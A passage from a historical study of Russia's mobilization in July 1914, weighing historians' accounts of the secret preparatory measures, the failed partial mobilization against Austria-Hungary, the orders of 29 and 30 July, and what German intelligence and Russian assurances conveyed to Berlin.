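The allegation about horses is more serious, but there is less evidence for it. According to the German collection, later information from occupied territory showed that Russian authorities had been taking horses everywhere since 26 July, far beyond what the regulation allowed. The collection cites no Russian order for this. Some of the reports may describe legal purchases of baggage horses, which a farmer or a traveller could easily have mistaken for a levy.

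### Was it a secret mobilization?

The best-known modern version of the charge comes from Sean McMeekin's *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011). McMeekin argues that Russia secretly began mobilizing on 25 July, five days before Nicholas ordered general mobilization. In his account, Sazonov knew that a partial mobilization was impossible and used the ultimatum to Serbia to distract London from Russia's military preparations. His larger aim was a war that would give Russia control of Constantinople and the straits.

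Frary finds the evidence for this plan thin in *Russia's Kriegsschuldfrage Revisited* ("Russia's War-Guilt Question Revisited"), a review of the book. By Frary's account, McMeekin's reading of July rests on a few consular reports, incomplete diaries and guesses about people's thoughts. Much of the material on Russian war aims comes from position papers that officials wrote after the war had begun. These objections weaken the argument about Sazonov's motives, but they do not settle what the army was doing, since Russia could have mobilized in secret without any design on Constantinople.

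Menning answers the military part of the charge by arguing that the Period Preparatory to War was not a secret mobilization, since it did not provide for a mass call-up of reservists, the assembly of troops, or the movement of large formations to the frontier. It provided for better readiness in a crisis, through measures such as recalling officers from leave and guarding railway bridges.

The regulation supports Menning on concentration. Units had their rail timetables but could not open them before mobilization. Figures in the German collection, which argues the opposite case, also support him. Its editors used the statements of Russian prisoners to count the units that had left their garrisons for the frontier each day. They found 19 departures between 23 and 29 July, and 53 on 30 and 31 July. The count depends on which prisoners the Germans questioned, and the editors had not finished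 going through the material. Even so, if concentration had begun in secret on 25 or 26 July, the count should have shown more departures before 30 July.

Menning's wording about assembly is a little too broad. The first list provided for frontier troops to gather in covering positions, and several regiments did so near the German border. But their task was to protect the mobilization of the armies behind them, and most of the formations that would make up those armies were still in their garrisons.

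The dispute over reservists is the hardest to settle. Menning is right that the regulation did not order a mass call-up, but it did allow reservists to be called for training, and the second list removed the budget limit. The German collection contains reports of such call-ups in Odessa, Moscow and the fortress of Osowiec between 27 and 29 July. Prisoners also told the Germans that many men who had come for exercises between April and June were still in uniform when war broke out. They said that the 280th Infantry Regiment, a reserve unit that did not exist in peacetime, was complete by 28 July and left Kiev for Kholm that day.

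If that is true, at least one unit had mobilized before the partial mobilization began. Rules of 1911 allowed the army to hold a "verification mobilization", in which it called up the reservists and horses of one or more localities and brought particular units to war strength as a test. The German editors name two other reserve regiments that went through such a test in July, one of them on 4 July, well before the ultimatum. Three regiments are too few to show a general policy, and prisoners questioned in wartime may have misremembered dates or told their captors what they wanted to hear.

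There is stronger evidence that most reservists stayed at home. On 29 July, Russian reservists were still working in the mines of German Silesia, and the next day the German General Staff had found no general call-up along the German frontier. On the evening of 29 July, Nicholas ordered all classes of reservists in the four southern and central districts to report, and ordered the authorities there to requisition horses and carts. The German editors call this the final stage of mobilizing the active units in those districts, but they also claim that the measures of 26 July had already put every active unit in European Russia on a war footing, with "only" some men and part of the horses missing.

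The main work of mobilization was calling up reservists, who made up a large part of the army's wartime strength. Russia had raised its infantry companies on the western frontier from 116 to 158 men in 1909, but French officers reported that a company in Russian Poland still had to absorb up to 80 reservists, which would have been about a third of its wartime strength. The secret increases of 1913 narrowed the gap only slightly. In one division of the Warsaw district, each regiment gained 180 privates, or about eleven per company if the regiment had the usual sixteen companies.

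Another explanation, given in the German collection, is that Russia deliberately delayed the general mobilization order until 30 July to complete its secret measures first. The editors infer this from the timing and the 1912 protocol, but cite no Russian order from July 1914 to that effect. The explanation also fits poorly with Nicholas's actions. He approved general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and approved it again the next day, which looks more like hesitation than a planned delay.

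On the available evidence, the measures Russia began on 26 July did not amount to a "secret mobilization", although there may have been local exceptions. They did reduce the work left for the first days of a real mobilization, because officers were back with their regiments, railway staffs were in place and frontier units were ready to cover the arrival of reservists. Russian planners counted their country's disadvantage in days, so this was a real gain, and it applied on the German frontier as well as the Austrian one.

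Historians also disagree about what Russian leaders hoped to achieve. Bobroff (2014), in *War accepted but unsought*, argues that they did not want war, but that they distrusted Germany after a decade of disputes, believed it was steering Austria-Hungary, and thought only a strong show of resolve could impress Berlin. His argument concerns the mobilization of the army, and it fits an open mobilization better than the Period Preparatory to War. A secret measure cannot deter the other side until they discover it, and by then the secrecy may look like proof of bad intentions. Russia did notify Germany of the partial mobilization of the four districts, on 29 July.

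## Why mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone failed

The preparatory measures could put little pressure on Vienna, which was not supposed to know about them. To apply that pressure, the Council of Ministers had approved a partial mobilization in principle on 24 July. The Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts would mobilize thirteen army corps, together with the two fleets, while the Warsaw and Vilna districts would not mobilize. The plan was meant to show that Russia was ready to fight for Serbia without making Germany fear an attack. Nicholas II ordered the partial mobilization around midnight on 29 July and replaced it with general mobilization about eighteen hours later.

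### Sazonov's idea and the General Staff

Partial mobilization was mainly the project of Sazonov, the foreign minister. According to Vandenbroeck's online essay *The Real Russian Origins of the First World War*, which appears to follow Lieven's *Towards the Flame* (2015) closely, he was using a military measure for largely diplomatic purposes. Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, did not tell the ministers on 24 July what was wrong with partial mobilization. He was new in his post and lacked either the knowledge or the strength of will to resist Sazonov. The Council's journal, in the World War I Document Archive, mentions reports on the military situation from the ministers of war, the navy and finance, but records no discussion of how four districts could mobilize without the others.

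Dobrorolsky's memoir portrays Yanushkevich more favorably. Yanushkevich sends for Dobrorolsky on 24 July and asks for the material on partial mobilization. Dobrorolsky warns him of its dangers, and Yanushkevich comes to agree but cannot persuade the emperor. Frantz summarized the memoir for German readers soon after it appeared, in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* ("The Russian Mobilization of 1914"). Frantz, an archivist at the German national archive, blamed Russia for the war but took Dobrorolsky's technical objections seriously.

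Both accounts could be true if Yanushkevich committed himself before he understood the problem. The order of events is hard to establish because Dobrorolsky's dates are unreliable here. Frantz reads Dobrorolsky as saying that Yanushkevich returned on the afternoon of 24 July from a crown council at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp near the capital. Vandenbroeck, citing the court journal, puts the meeting at eleven the next morning. Whichever date is right, nothing suggests that the ministers knew of the defects when they approved the idea.

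Sazonov supported partial mobilization for several days. Dobrorolsky attributes this solely to optimism. He calls 25, 26 and 27 July days of torment for the optimists, and he counts Sazonov among them.

McMeekin believes that Sazonov knew partial mobilization could not work, and calls it a diplomatic trick in a passage that Tarasov quotes. He argues that it was meant to show France and especially Britain that Russia had given Germany no excuse for war. McMeekin relies on Dobrorolsky for the technical case against the plan, but in Dobrorolsky's account the officers saw the defects while Sazonov went on believing in it. McMeekin's theory is also hard to reconcile with the night of 29 July, when Nicholas stopped a general mobilization that his advisers wanted and the army actually sent out the partial order.

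### Why four districts could not easily mobilize alone

Dobrorolsky's basic objection was that Russia had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone. Even variant A of Mobilization Schedule 19 used the whole army. To mobilize only four military districts, the staff would have had to improvise a completely new deployment in the middle of a crisis.

The districts also shared reservists. Frantz explains that the Moscow and Kazan districts covered the Russian heartland, where many reservists belonged to units stationed elsewhere. Suppose a reservist living near Moscow was due to join a regiment in the Warsaw district. Under partial mobilization he would be called up, but his regiment would not be mobilized. Officials could keep him waiting at a collection point or put him into a different unit. If general mobilization followed a few days later, his own regiment would need him, and officials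 would have to locate him and find him a place on a train.

When it mobilized, the Russian army had to move a large share of its reservists between military districts at once. The Guards Corps in the St Petersburg district was an extreme case, since it drew its reservists from across the empire. A call-up in four districts would therefore have disrupted units far outside them.

The army was already trying to make each district able to mobilize on its own and, according to Dobrorolsky, hoped to achieve this by the end of 1914. Sazonov asked for a partial mobilization a few months before the army expected to be able to carry one out cleanly.

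Geography was also a problem, since the planners needed the Warsaw district for a war with Austria-Hungary as well as for one with Germany. Leaving it out of the partial mobilization reassured Germany but left the northern side of Galicia uncovered, where Russia meant to make one of its main attacks.

### The railway from Lublin to Kovel

The railway from Lublin to Kovel, which had worried the General Staff in 1912, shows how these problems combined. The two corps guarding it, XIV and XIX, belonged to the Warsaw district, but the corps due to join them in the Fourth and Fifth Armies came from Moscow and Kazan.

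Under partial mobilization, the corps in these armies from Moscow and Kazan would have come up to war strength. XIV and XIX Corps, which were closest to the enemy, would not have, because their district would have remained on a peace footing. If the French reports on companies in Russian Poland were right, each of these two corps could have been short of about a third of its riflemen.

The staff would then have had to decide where to send the corps from the interior. If it had followed the existing timetable and sent them to the Lublin–Kovel line, they would have arrived in a district whose own troops and supply services were still on a peace footing. The district also bordered Germany, so Berlin might well have found this partial mobilization as alarming as a general one.

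The staff could also have sent the other corps to the Kiev district, further from Germany. This would have suited the diplomats better, but it would have required new timetables and left XIV and XIX Corps to hold the railway alone. It would also have been difficult to reverse, because moving a single corps back from Kiev to Lublin would have occupied a double-track line for about four more days, just when the general mobilization needed every train.

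The remaining choice was to mobilize these corps and keep them at home. That would have avoided most of the railway trouble and might have been enough as a diplomatic signal. But Austria-Hungary could have deployed its forces in Galicia while the troops meant to stop them were still several days' journey away.

The fighting in August suggests that the generals had reason to worry about this stretch of the front. Vandenbroeck notes that the Guards Corps and the III Caucasian Corps arrived only just in time to keep the Austrians out of Lublin. Neither corps came from the four districts, so partial mobilization would have left both on a peacetime footing. Russia only narrowly saved the town even though general mobilization had gone roughly to plan.

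### Impossible, or only costly?

In a later version of his recollections, published in Moscow in 1929, Dobrorolsky wrote that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. In Tarasov's summary, the danger was a breakdown in transport and supply if Russia then had to announce a general mobilization as well. Historians often write that partial mobilization was technically impossible, usually citing Dobrorolsky, but this goes somewhat further than he did.

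The 1921 memoir, as Frantz summarizes it, already argued that improvising a partial mobilization would have had disastrous consequences for the whole army if general mobilization proved necessary a few days later. The plan was dangerous because general mobilization might have to follow the partial one. Russia could mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone if that was the only country it was going to fight.

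Dobrorolsky thought Germany was very unlikely to stay out of a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary, because the two powers were close allies. He was also convinced they wanted war and would not wait for Russia to finish its army reforms. Frantz accepted that general mobilization was a defensive precaution if this belief was right, but he thought it was wrong and that Dobrorolsky had given no grounds for it. In Frantz's view, the General Staff was therefore recommending a step to which Germany could only reply by fighting.

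The technical argument was therefore partly political, because the case against partial mobilization depended on whether Germany would fight. Officers could estimate how much disorder a change of plan would cause, but they had no special knowledge of what Germany would do. A minister who thought Germany would probably stay out had good reason to risk disorder for a better chance of peace. But ministers were badly placed to argue, since nobody outside the General Staff had the expertise to check what it told them about mobilization.

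General Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster general, opposed partial mobilization more forcefully than Yanushkevich had. He was on leave when the ministers first discussed the plan and had returned by 28 July. According to Vandenbroeck, Danilov knew the plans better than his chief did and argued that partial mobilization would be fatal. Vandenbroeck finds it hard to judge whether Danilov was right but sees no reason to doubt that the generals were sincere. This seems fair because, although military men had an obvious interest in a complete mobilization, XIV and XIX Corps really were in the wrong district.

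Austria-Hungary is the closest thing to a test case because, unlike Russia, it had prepared for a partial mobilization. Its army had one group for Serbia, one for Galicia and a third, the "B Echelon", that could go to either front. The chief of its General Staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had repeatedly said he could redirect the B Echelon without much delay if he knew by the fifth day of mobilization that Russia was entering the war.

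Conrad sent the B Echelon towards Serbia and then had to turn it round. *The First World War* contrasts his assurances with the delays that followed. By Vandenbroeck's account, the troops reached Galicia too late for the first battles, and the offensive against Serbia failed without them. Conrad's poor decisions were partly to blame, but Austria-Hungary had at least planned for such a switch, and Russia had not. It is reasonable to conclude that Russia could have carried out a partial mobilization, but that turning it into a general one would have delayed its forces by days and perhaps kept several corps out of the first battles.

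Vandenbroeck points out that if the Russian generals were right that a partial mobilization would cause confusion, the German General Staff should have been pleased to see one and waited for the confusion to spread.

Russia also arguably had no military need to rush any mobilization. The Russian General Staff knew in outline that Germany would attack France first, so a large German invasion of Russia was not an immediate danger. Austria-Hungary was sending troops south, and the more it sent to Serbia, the weaker its army in Galicia became.

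This argument is persuasive about defending Russian territory, but the Russian staff was also planning to help its allies. A staff conference in November 1912 had resolved that Russia's operations should be fully under way before Austria-Hungary finished fighting Serbia. Yakov Zhilinsky, then chief of the General Staff, had promised France in 1911 that Russia would attack Germany after the fifteenth day of mobilization. A delay would have made both commitments harder to keep, even if nobody was about to invade Russia.

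The promise to France left little room for delay. In August 1914 the Russian Second Army invaded East Prussia without a fifth of its infantry and part of its cavalry, and the Germans destroyed it at Tannenberg. One can take this as proof that Russia could not spare a single day or that the timetable was foolish, but in July the generals treated the timetable as fixed.

### Six corps, then thirteen

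Russia's estimate of Austria-Hungary's preparations made the limited plan look even weaker. On 24 July the Russian consul general in Budapest made the first report of Austrian troops moving south. By 27 July the General Staff had counted six full corps and parts of two others, apparently meant for Serbia. It had also learned that VIII and IX Corps, in Bohemia, were handing out call-up notices.

Sukhomlinov sent this estimate to Nicholas and the Foreign Ministry. An addendum, which Menning quotes, warned that the Austro-Hungarian army could start mobilizing before any announcement, and that in the frontier districts it would do so "without any doubt", as the events of 1912 had shown. The officers applied the rule they had drawn from that crisis and assumed that the three corps in Galicia were mobilizing in secret.

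On 28 July the total jumped to thirteen corps, more than three-quarters of the Austro-Hungarian army. Menning does not itemize this total, which probably consists of the six full corps, the two partial ones, the two in Bohemia and the three in Galicia. (Russia's own plan coincidentally also involved thirteen corps.) General Nikolai Monkevits, a former head of the intelligence section, reminded his colleagues that the late Agent No. 25 had put the force needed against Serbia at seven corps at most, so thirteen seemed far too many for a local war.

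According to *The First World War*, Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, about half its army, so the estimate of 27 July was close and that of 28 July was five corps too high. Three of those five were probably the Galician corps. The forces meant for use against Russia could not begin mobilizing until 4 August, after a preliminary "alarm" on 2 August. Menning reports that further intelligence on 28 July seemed to confirm that the Galician corps had begun mobilizing, but what Russian agents had seen was not the start of the official mobilization.

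The other two may have come from counting the Bohemian corps twice. Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers on 30 July that four of the mobilized corps were in the south of the monarchy and others were in Bohemia, which suggests that Austria-Hungary's eight already included VIII and IX Corps. If the Russians counted those corps among the first eight and then added them again, the total would have been thirteen. The surviving figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

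Russian officers had few ways of catching the mistake. They had lost their two most important agents in the Austro-Hungarian army since the crisis of 1912, and events now moved too quickly for new ones to report. Fresh news from Vienna had helped Russia to wait in 1912, but this time the General Staff had to rely on what it remembered.

Even a correct count of eight corps would have set off the alarm, because the threshold was seven. Bethmann Hollweg gave an innocent explanation for the extra troops, saying that the Bohemian corps were mostly of local value because the loyalty of the Czechs was doubtful. Trachtenberg's essay in the H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) debate on 1914, which Jervis introduced, reports these remarks. A Russian officer had little reason to accept this explanation, but it shows that a threshold of seven was too low to distinguish a war against Serbia from a war against Russia.

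The estimate of thirteen also did not by itself justify mobilizing against Germany. If Austria-Hungary was massing in Galicia, Russia needed more troops on that front, including those in the southern part of the Warsaw district. The reason to mobilize the Vilna and St Petersburg districts as well was that Russia expected Germany to join in and feared being caught halfway through a partial mobilization when it did.

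### 28 July: a warning to the districts

News of Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia reached the General Staff in the middle of the afternoon on 28 July. According to Dobrorolsky, Sazonov lost his optimism that day and told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that the army should not put off mobilizing any longer. Vandenbroeck writes that Sazonov's mood rose and fell until the afternoon of 29 July, when the Foreign Ministry finally lost hope after a German warning. The staff kept both options open on the evening of 28 July by drafting two orders for Nicholas to sign, one for partial and one for general mobilization.

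Yanushkevich also sent a warning that the first day of general mobilization would be 30 July. Historians disagree about when he sent it. Menning dates the warning to the evening of 28 July, before Nicholas had signed anything. Frantz prints the text of such a telegram to Warsaw and dates it 29 July, but could not establish the hour it left or arrived.

Frantz used the later date, 29 July, to defend the General Staff. If Nicholas had already signed the order for general mobilization that morning, Yanushkevich was only telling the districts to get ready while his officers dealt with the formalities. If Menning's earlier date is right, Yanushkevich announced a day for general mobilization while the emperor could still choose partial mobilization. The telegram may have gone out late on 28 July and reached Warsaw on 29 July. In that case, Yanushkevich sent it at least a night before Nicholas signed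 the order.

After the warning, General Scheidemann mobilized his II Corps at Grodno on 30 July. Frantz suspects he acted too soon, on his own initiative, after receiving a message that only told him to stand ready.

### 29 July: two mobilizations in one day

Dobrorolsky writes that Yanushkevich handed him the order for general mobilization in the morning, already signed by the emperor. Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, a popular history, has Nicholas signing the orders for both partial and general mobilization that morning, so that Sazonov could use whichever he needed. In Vandenbroeck's account, Nicholas approved general mobilization only in the afternoon, after his advisers had pleaded with him. Perhaps he signed both orders early and released one later, which would reconcile the three accounts, but no source confirms this.

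Nicholas had also heard the opposite advice. Ivan Goremykin, the chairman of the Council of Ministers, saw him on the morning of 29 July and opposed general mobilization. The date comes from the court journal. The retired ambassador Roman Rosen, who was campaigning on the same side, dated the meeting to 30 July in his memoirs, but the journal is better evidence because it was kept daily.

The order needed the signatures of three ministers before the telegraph office could send it, and Dobrorolsky spent most of the day collecting them. Frantz lists the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs. Other accounts based on Dobrorolsky describe a visit to Nikolai Maklakov, the minister of the interior, so Frantz probably named the wrong minister. Maklakov said that the war could not be popular with the people and that revolutionary ideas meant more to them than a victory over Germany. Then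 he signed, remarking that "one cannot escape one's fate". The navy minister, Admiral Ivan Grigorovich, could hardly believe the order and said that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany's.

Meanwhile Sazonov was telling the German ambassador, Pourtalès, about a partial mobilization in four districts. He defended it by pointing out that Austria-Hungary had mobilized eight corps, which was correct, although his own General Staff had put the number at thirteen the day before. As they spoke, Dobrorolsky was carrying round an order to mobilize every district. Russia told only the representatives of friendly powers that general mobilization was under way.

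By about 9:30 p.m., the telegraph office was ready to send the order. Yanushkevich then telephoned Dobrorolsky and told him to stop. Nicholas had received a telegram from his cousin Wilhelm that seemed to offer hope of peace. He declared in great agitation that he would "not become responsible for a monstrous slaughter". He decided on partial mobilization instead and took sole responsibility for it. The telegram for the four districts left around midnight.

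The cancellation made Sazonov's announcement true a few hours after he had made it, but some of his own officials did not know about it at first. At eleven that night, a member of the Foreign Ministry called on the French ambassador and told him that Russia would openly mobilize thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary and secretly begin a general mobilization. By Dobrorolsky's timing, the general order had been cancelled an hour and a half earlier. The official was probably following instructions from earlier in the evening.

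This confusion helps to explain the later story that Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich deceived Nicholas and let the general mobilization go ahead despite his order. Dobrorolsky denied it. He had served under both men and was also defending his own conduct, but the rest of the evidence supports him. The army sent the partial order, and the next day the generals were still begging Nicholas to change his mind, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had already ignored him.

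### 30 July: the general order

At eleven in the morning Sazonov met Yanushkevich and Alexander Krivoshein, the minister of agriculture and the most influential civilian in the government. Yanushkevich and Sukhomlinov then telephoned Nicholas and asked him to return to general mobilization, but he refused. The ministers also had the president of the Duma, the Russian parliament, write a memorandum supporting general mobilization.

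Yanushkevich gave Sazonov a political argument to take to the tsar. According to Dobrorolsky, the argument was that Wilhelm might use the time to extract a promise of neutrality from France, and that Germany would declare war once Russia was stuck in partial mobilization and unready to fight. Sazonov had wanted to avoid mobilizing on the German frontier so that Germany would have no reason to fight, but he now had to explain that this would tempt Germany to attack.

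The sources disagree about the hour of the decision. Dobrorolsky writes that Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the emperor's consent at about one in the afternoon. Vandenbroeck, relying on the Foreign Ministry's daily record and the court journal, writes that Sazonov went in to see Nicholas at three and talked to him for an hour. Vandenbroeck's timing is safer, because Dobrorolsky was writing seven years later and in exile. The telephone call must then have come after the audience, since it reported the result.

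Nicholas gave way reluctantly, saying that it meant sending "hundreds of thousands of Russian men to their deaths". A member of his household noticed how exhausted he looked. Sazonov then telephoned Yanushkevich, told him to give his orders and advised him to disappear for the rest of the day. In another version of the call, Sazonov told him to smash his telephone. Either way, Sazonov wanted to make sure that Nicholas could not cancel the order a second time.

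Dobrorolsky's office sent the order for general mobilization a few minutes after six in the evening. The partial mobilization it replaced had been too brief to test the generals' predictions about it. The general mobilization could not stay secret for long, since the army had to put up red posters across the empire to call in its reservists, and the German government knew about it by the next morning.

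## What reached Berlin: agents' reports and Russian assurances

German officers had been following Russia's preparations for five days when the red posters went up. They noticed the first measures almost at once and described events along the German frontier fairly accurately. Their worst mistake was believing that Russia had mobilized the Kiev and Odessa districts, opposite Austria-Hungary, about three days before it did. Meanwhile, Russian ministers and generals were giving the German embassy assurances about the same measures, and the Germans had to decide how far to believe them.

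### Section IIIb and its travellers

The German army's secret service was Section IIIb of the General Staff, run since April 1913 by Major Walter Nicolai. *Vorwort der Herausgeber* ("Editors' Preface"), in the edition of Nicolai's war papers, says that people knew the section at best from the books in which he justified himself after 1918. *War Premeditated?* (Trumpener 1976) uses better material, much of it from a long typescript history by an officer named Gempp, who ran the section's post in Königsberg in 1914 and later became Nicolai's deputy. The service had destroyed some of its files in 1918–19, so Gempp relied partly on colleagues' memories. Trumpener checked the history against surviving documents and found it generally very reliable, though it is still the service's own account.

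The section posted intelligence officers to corps headquarters in the border regions. Foreign services could identify them easily because the army's printed rank list named them just after the regular corps staff, almost always with a note that they belonged to the General Staff. The section's longest-serving agent, a well-connected aristocrat of Austrian background known as "Number 17", had started in the 1860s and was still working in 1914, but he reported on France.

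The section had resident agents for Russia, including one in Ukraine who could send cables. In a crisis it also used "tension travellers", people with an ordinary reason to be on a train, who reported what they saw at stations and garrisons. Nicolai had sent some to Russia once before, in March 1914, when German and Russian newspapers were attacking each other. One of the July travellers, Stratton, was an executive of the Pyrene Company in London. He later went to Russia a second time for the German intelligence officer in Stockholm, who reported that Stratton was unwilling to work against Britain. Another, Henoumont, had made two round trips to Warsaw by 30 July. Such travellers could count trains but had little chance of learning what orders the troops on board had received.

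The embassy in St Petersburg reported to Berlin separately. Major Bernhard von Eggeling was its military attaché, and the German emperor also had a personal military representative at the Russian court. The remaining reports came from consuls, merchants and people living along the frontier.

On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to assess the incoming information. Its members were the staff of the 10th Department and one officer each from the 1st, 2nd and 3rd Departments and Section IIIb, so Nicolai's section had only one officer in the group that judged its reports. The board wrote a summary each day from 27 to 30 July, covering news received up to about four in the afternoon. Colonel von Griesheim signed at least the last three. Trumpener found copies of the summaries in the files of the Württemberg war ministers.

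*Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* gives a fuller list of incoming reports. For each day it lists the reports that had arrived by ten in the evening, what one could conclude from them, and what had really happened. It omits uncorroborated reports from doubtful sources, which makes the intelligence service look more accurate than it was. The conclusions were also written in 1919, when the actual events were already known.

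### 26 and 27 July: a mobilization that had not happened

The reports of 26 July were confusing. A merchant back from Russia said that mobilization was under way, though slowly. Alexander Izvolsky, the Russian ambassador in Paris, told a gendarmerie officer while passing through the frontier station of Wirballen that Russia had ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa the evening before. Eggeling had heard rumours about Warsaw, Moscow, Kiev and Odessa, but still regarded them as unconfirmed. According to the 1919 editors, the staff could conclude that no order had gone out, because an order would have led to direct reports from the frontier.

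That argument was good for the Warsaw and Vilna districts, which bordered Germany, but much weaker for Kiev and Odessa, where no German corps was watching from across the border. For the south, the staff depended on a few agents, the consuls and the embassy. During 26 July Eggeling changed his mind. Pourtalès telegraphed that the attaché now thought it certain that Russia had ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa, questionable in Warsaw and Moscow, and unlikely so far elsewhere.

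The board accepted this. Its summary of 27 July assumed that mobilization orders had already gone out "for Kiev and Odessa", a mistake that *War Premeditated?* traces mainly to Eggeling's report. The French military attaché made the same mistake in his report to Paris. The Bavarian envoy, Grunelius, also made it in a telegram of 2.18 p.m. on 26 July, printed by Dirr, which narrowed his report of the night before and called mobilization "confirmed" only for Kiev and Odessa.

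The two attachés, the envoy and the Russian ambassador may not have been independent sources, so their agreement may be weaker corroboration than it looks. In a later telegram, Grunelius gave the German embassy as his source for news of military preparations, so his "confirmation" may have repeated Eggeling's opinion. All four men may also have heard of the Council of Ministers' conditional decision of 24 July about mobilizing four districts, and second-hand accounts could easily have omitted the condition. No source traces the rumour to its origin, but such an omission would explain why it named the right districts three days too early.

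Reports of "mobilization" were also hard to interpret. Travellers reported "complete mobilization" in Kovno but added that nobody had published an order for it. They had probably seen troops coming back from camp, officers returning from leave and a town in a state of war, as they would have in a real mobilization. Even reports of reservists and horses were ambiguous, because Russia called up reservists for training and legally bought horses without mobilizing.

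The reports from the German frontier were better. Three of them described the same three trains, which brought 300 men of the 109th Infantry Regiment and a battery of guns from Kovno to Wirballen at three in the morning on 27 July. A Russian staff colonel staying at the German spa of Kösen received a telegram recalling him to Warsaw. The news that Kovno was in a state of war was correct.

The behaviour of the Russian border guard was harder to interpret. The guard came under the Finance Ministry in peacetime, but it was well trained and had a role in the army's operations. Many earlier reports had told German intelligence that the guard would withdraw from the frontier only when Russia ordered mobilization, so its withdrawal was an important warning sign. On 27 July guards left their posts opposite Neidenburg in East Prussia and at a couple of other places. By the editors' account, the staff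 correctly decided that a few local withdrawals proved nothing.

The Germans did not see that a single regulation connected these measures. German officers had heard of a "war preparation period" before 1914, but they captured the regulation only during the war, and none of the conclusions printed for these days mentions it. An officer who had the regulation's two lists of measures could have checked the recalls, the railway guards and the covering troops against them, and seen that the lists stopped short of a general call-up. Without the lists, each new measure looked like another part of a secret Russian mobilization.

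The editors' conclusions for 27 July do not include the mistake about Kiev and Odessa. The editors quote Eggeling's opinion among the day's reports but describe a staff that was still unsure. The summary the board wrote that afternoon was less careful than the editors' conclusions.

### 28 and 29 July: the mistake corrected

By the evening of 28 July the staff again doubted that Russia had ordered any mobilization, although many raw reports still described mobilization in progress, most often in Odessa, Kiev and Warsaw. The staff changed its mind because Eggeling had withdrawn his earlier opinion. The Russian war minister, Sukhomlinov, had given him his word of honour that there was no mobilization order, and Eggeling now believed that Russia had taken its preparations very far but had not declared mobilization. This was accurate, and on this point Sukhomlinov was a better source than the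 German agents.

The board's second summary used the term *Grenzschutz* (frontier protection), which Trumpener takes to mean a covering force of regular troops. The term described the troops at Wirballen well. Posting a covering force suggests that a government thinks mobilization may follow, but the government can still send the force home.

Much of the other news on 28 July was also sound. Contractors for the army's feeding stations on the railways had received instructions on 26 July to prepare for large numbers of troops. Three reports described soldiers in marching order at Warsaw's stations, and the British ambassador independently told London that infantry were leaving Warsaw for the frontier. Four reports of reservists being called up were less certain. In *Die Krisis* ("The Crisis"), a defence of German policy, the former diplomat Bülow (1922) counts fifteen reports of Russian war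 preparations by that evening in the published German documents alone.

On 29 July the staff again drew on reports about the border guard. In some places the guard had returned to its old positions, which the staff took as confirmation that Russia had not issued a mobilization order, at least on the German frontier. Infantry at Wirballen were digging trenches and gun positions, and similar detachments seemed to be forming at several other places. Besides the reports of call-ups in Osowiec and Moscow, the staff had others that reservists elsewhere in north-western Poland had only been told to hold themselves ready. In the summary it finished that afternoon, the board concluded, correctly at that point, that there was still no real mobilization order but that Russia's secret preparations were far advanced.

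Moltke (1914) was equally careful in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to Bethmann Hollweg from the same day. He wrote that Russia was preparing to mobilize twelve corps in the Kiev, Odessa and Moscow districts, and dropped the claim that two of the districts were already mobilizing. The real plan was for thirteen corps and included Kazan.

The news agency Reuters reported more specifically that Russia had ordered partial mobilization in the south and south-west on the evening of 28 July. Nicholas did not order it until about midnight on 29 July, but according to Bülow, Russia had announced the measure on 28 July, so Reuters probably mistook the announcement for the order.

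The most important event of 29 July, the general mobilization order that Nicholas cancelled that evening, does not appear in the day's reports.

### 30 July: a few hours behind

Some traces of the cancelled order may have reached Berlin the next day. According to *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg*, officials in Kalisz had issued a mobilization order at midnight and then withdrawn it. There was also a report that I Corps in St Petersburg had received its order on the afternoon of 29 July, and a rumour in Warsaw that the authorities would publish one at noon on 30 July. The editors do not explain the withdrawn order in Kalisz, which would fit either the cancelled general order or Yanushkevich's warning to the districts. To an officer in Berlin who knew of neither, these were more of the contradictory mobilization rumours he had been reading since Sunday.

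The agents' reports were mostly about the south. Henoumont, just back from his second trip to Warsaw, telegraphed that he had seen "numerous troop transports from Kiev toward the Austrian border". The agent in Ukraine cabled that the 9th Infantry Division had left Poltava for Kiev. But in its fourth summary the board listed Kovno, Grodno, Riga, Libau, Białystok and Vilna as reportedly under martial law. Four of the six lay on or near the routes to East Prussia, so anyone reading the list could see that Russia was preparing for more than a war with Austria-Hungary.

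A message from St Petersburg that morning correctly listed Odessa, Kiev, Moscow and Kazan as the districts where Russia had published the partial mobilization order, and Vilna, St Petersburg and Warsaw as those where it had not. Another report wrongly added Warsaw to the mobilizing districts. Several more described troops leaving St Petersburg, which Eggeling contradicted. Late in the evening the staff heard from a reliable source that Moscow had called up reservists of all classes that morning. This was much better evidence of a real mobilization than the earlier stories about individual regiments and fortresses.

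The Russian cavalry worried the staff most. The 2nd and 3rd Cavalry Divisions had advance troops close to the East Prussian border, and three more divisions seemed to be gathering. Cavalry needed few reservists, so these divisions could have crossed the border long before the infantry was ready.

Griesheim's board probably finished its last summary at about four in the afternoon, when Sazonov was still with Nicholas or had just left him. The order for general mobilization went out two hours later. According to the editors' reconstruction, by ten that evening, four hours after the order, the staff thought mobilization was imminent in the Warsaw district and had vague reports of it from the Vilna and St Petersburg districts.

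### What Russian officials told the embassy

The table gives the main Russian assurances as the two German collections report them, so the wording comes from the German side. Bülow also cites Russia's own published papers for assurances on 29 July that its measures were not aimed at Germany.

| Date | Who spoke to whom | Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Sazonov to Pourtalès | There is no mobilization order of any kind. | True |
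| 26 July | Sazonov to Pourtalès | Russia is making "certain military preparations" so that nobody can surprise it. | Literally true but misleading |
| 26 July, evening | Sukhomlinov to Eggeling | There is no mobilization order, and Russia is only making preparations. | True |
| 26 July, evening | Sukhomlinov to Eggeling | The army is not calling up a single reservist or taking a single horse. | Literally true but misleading |
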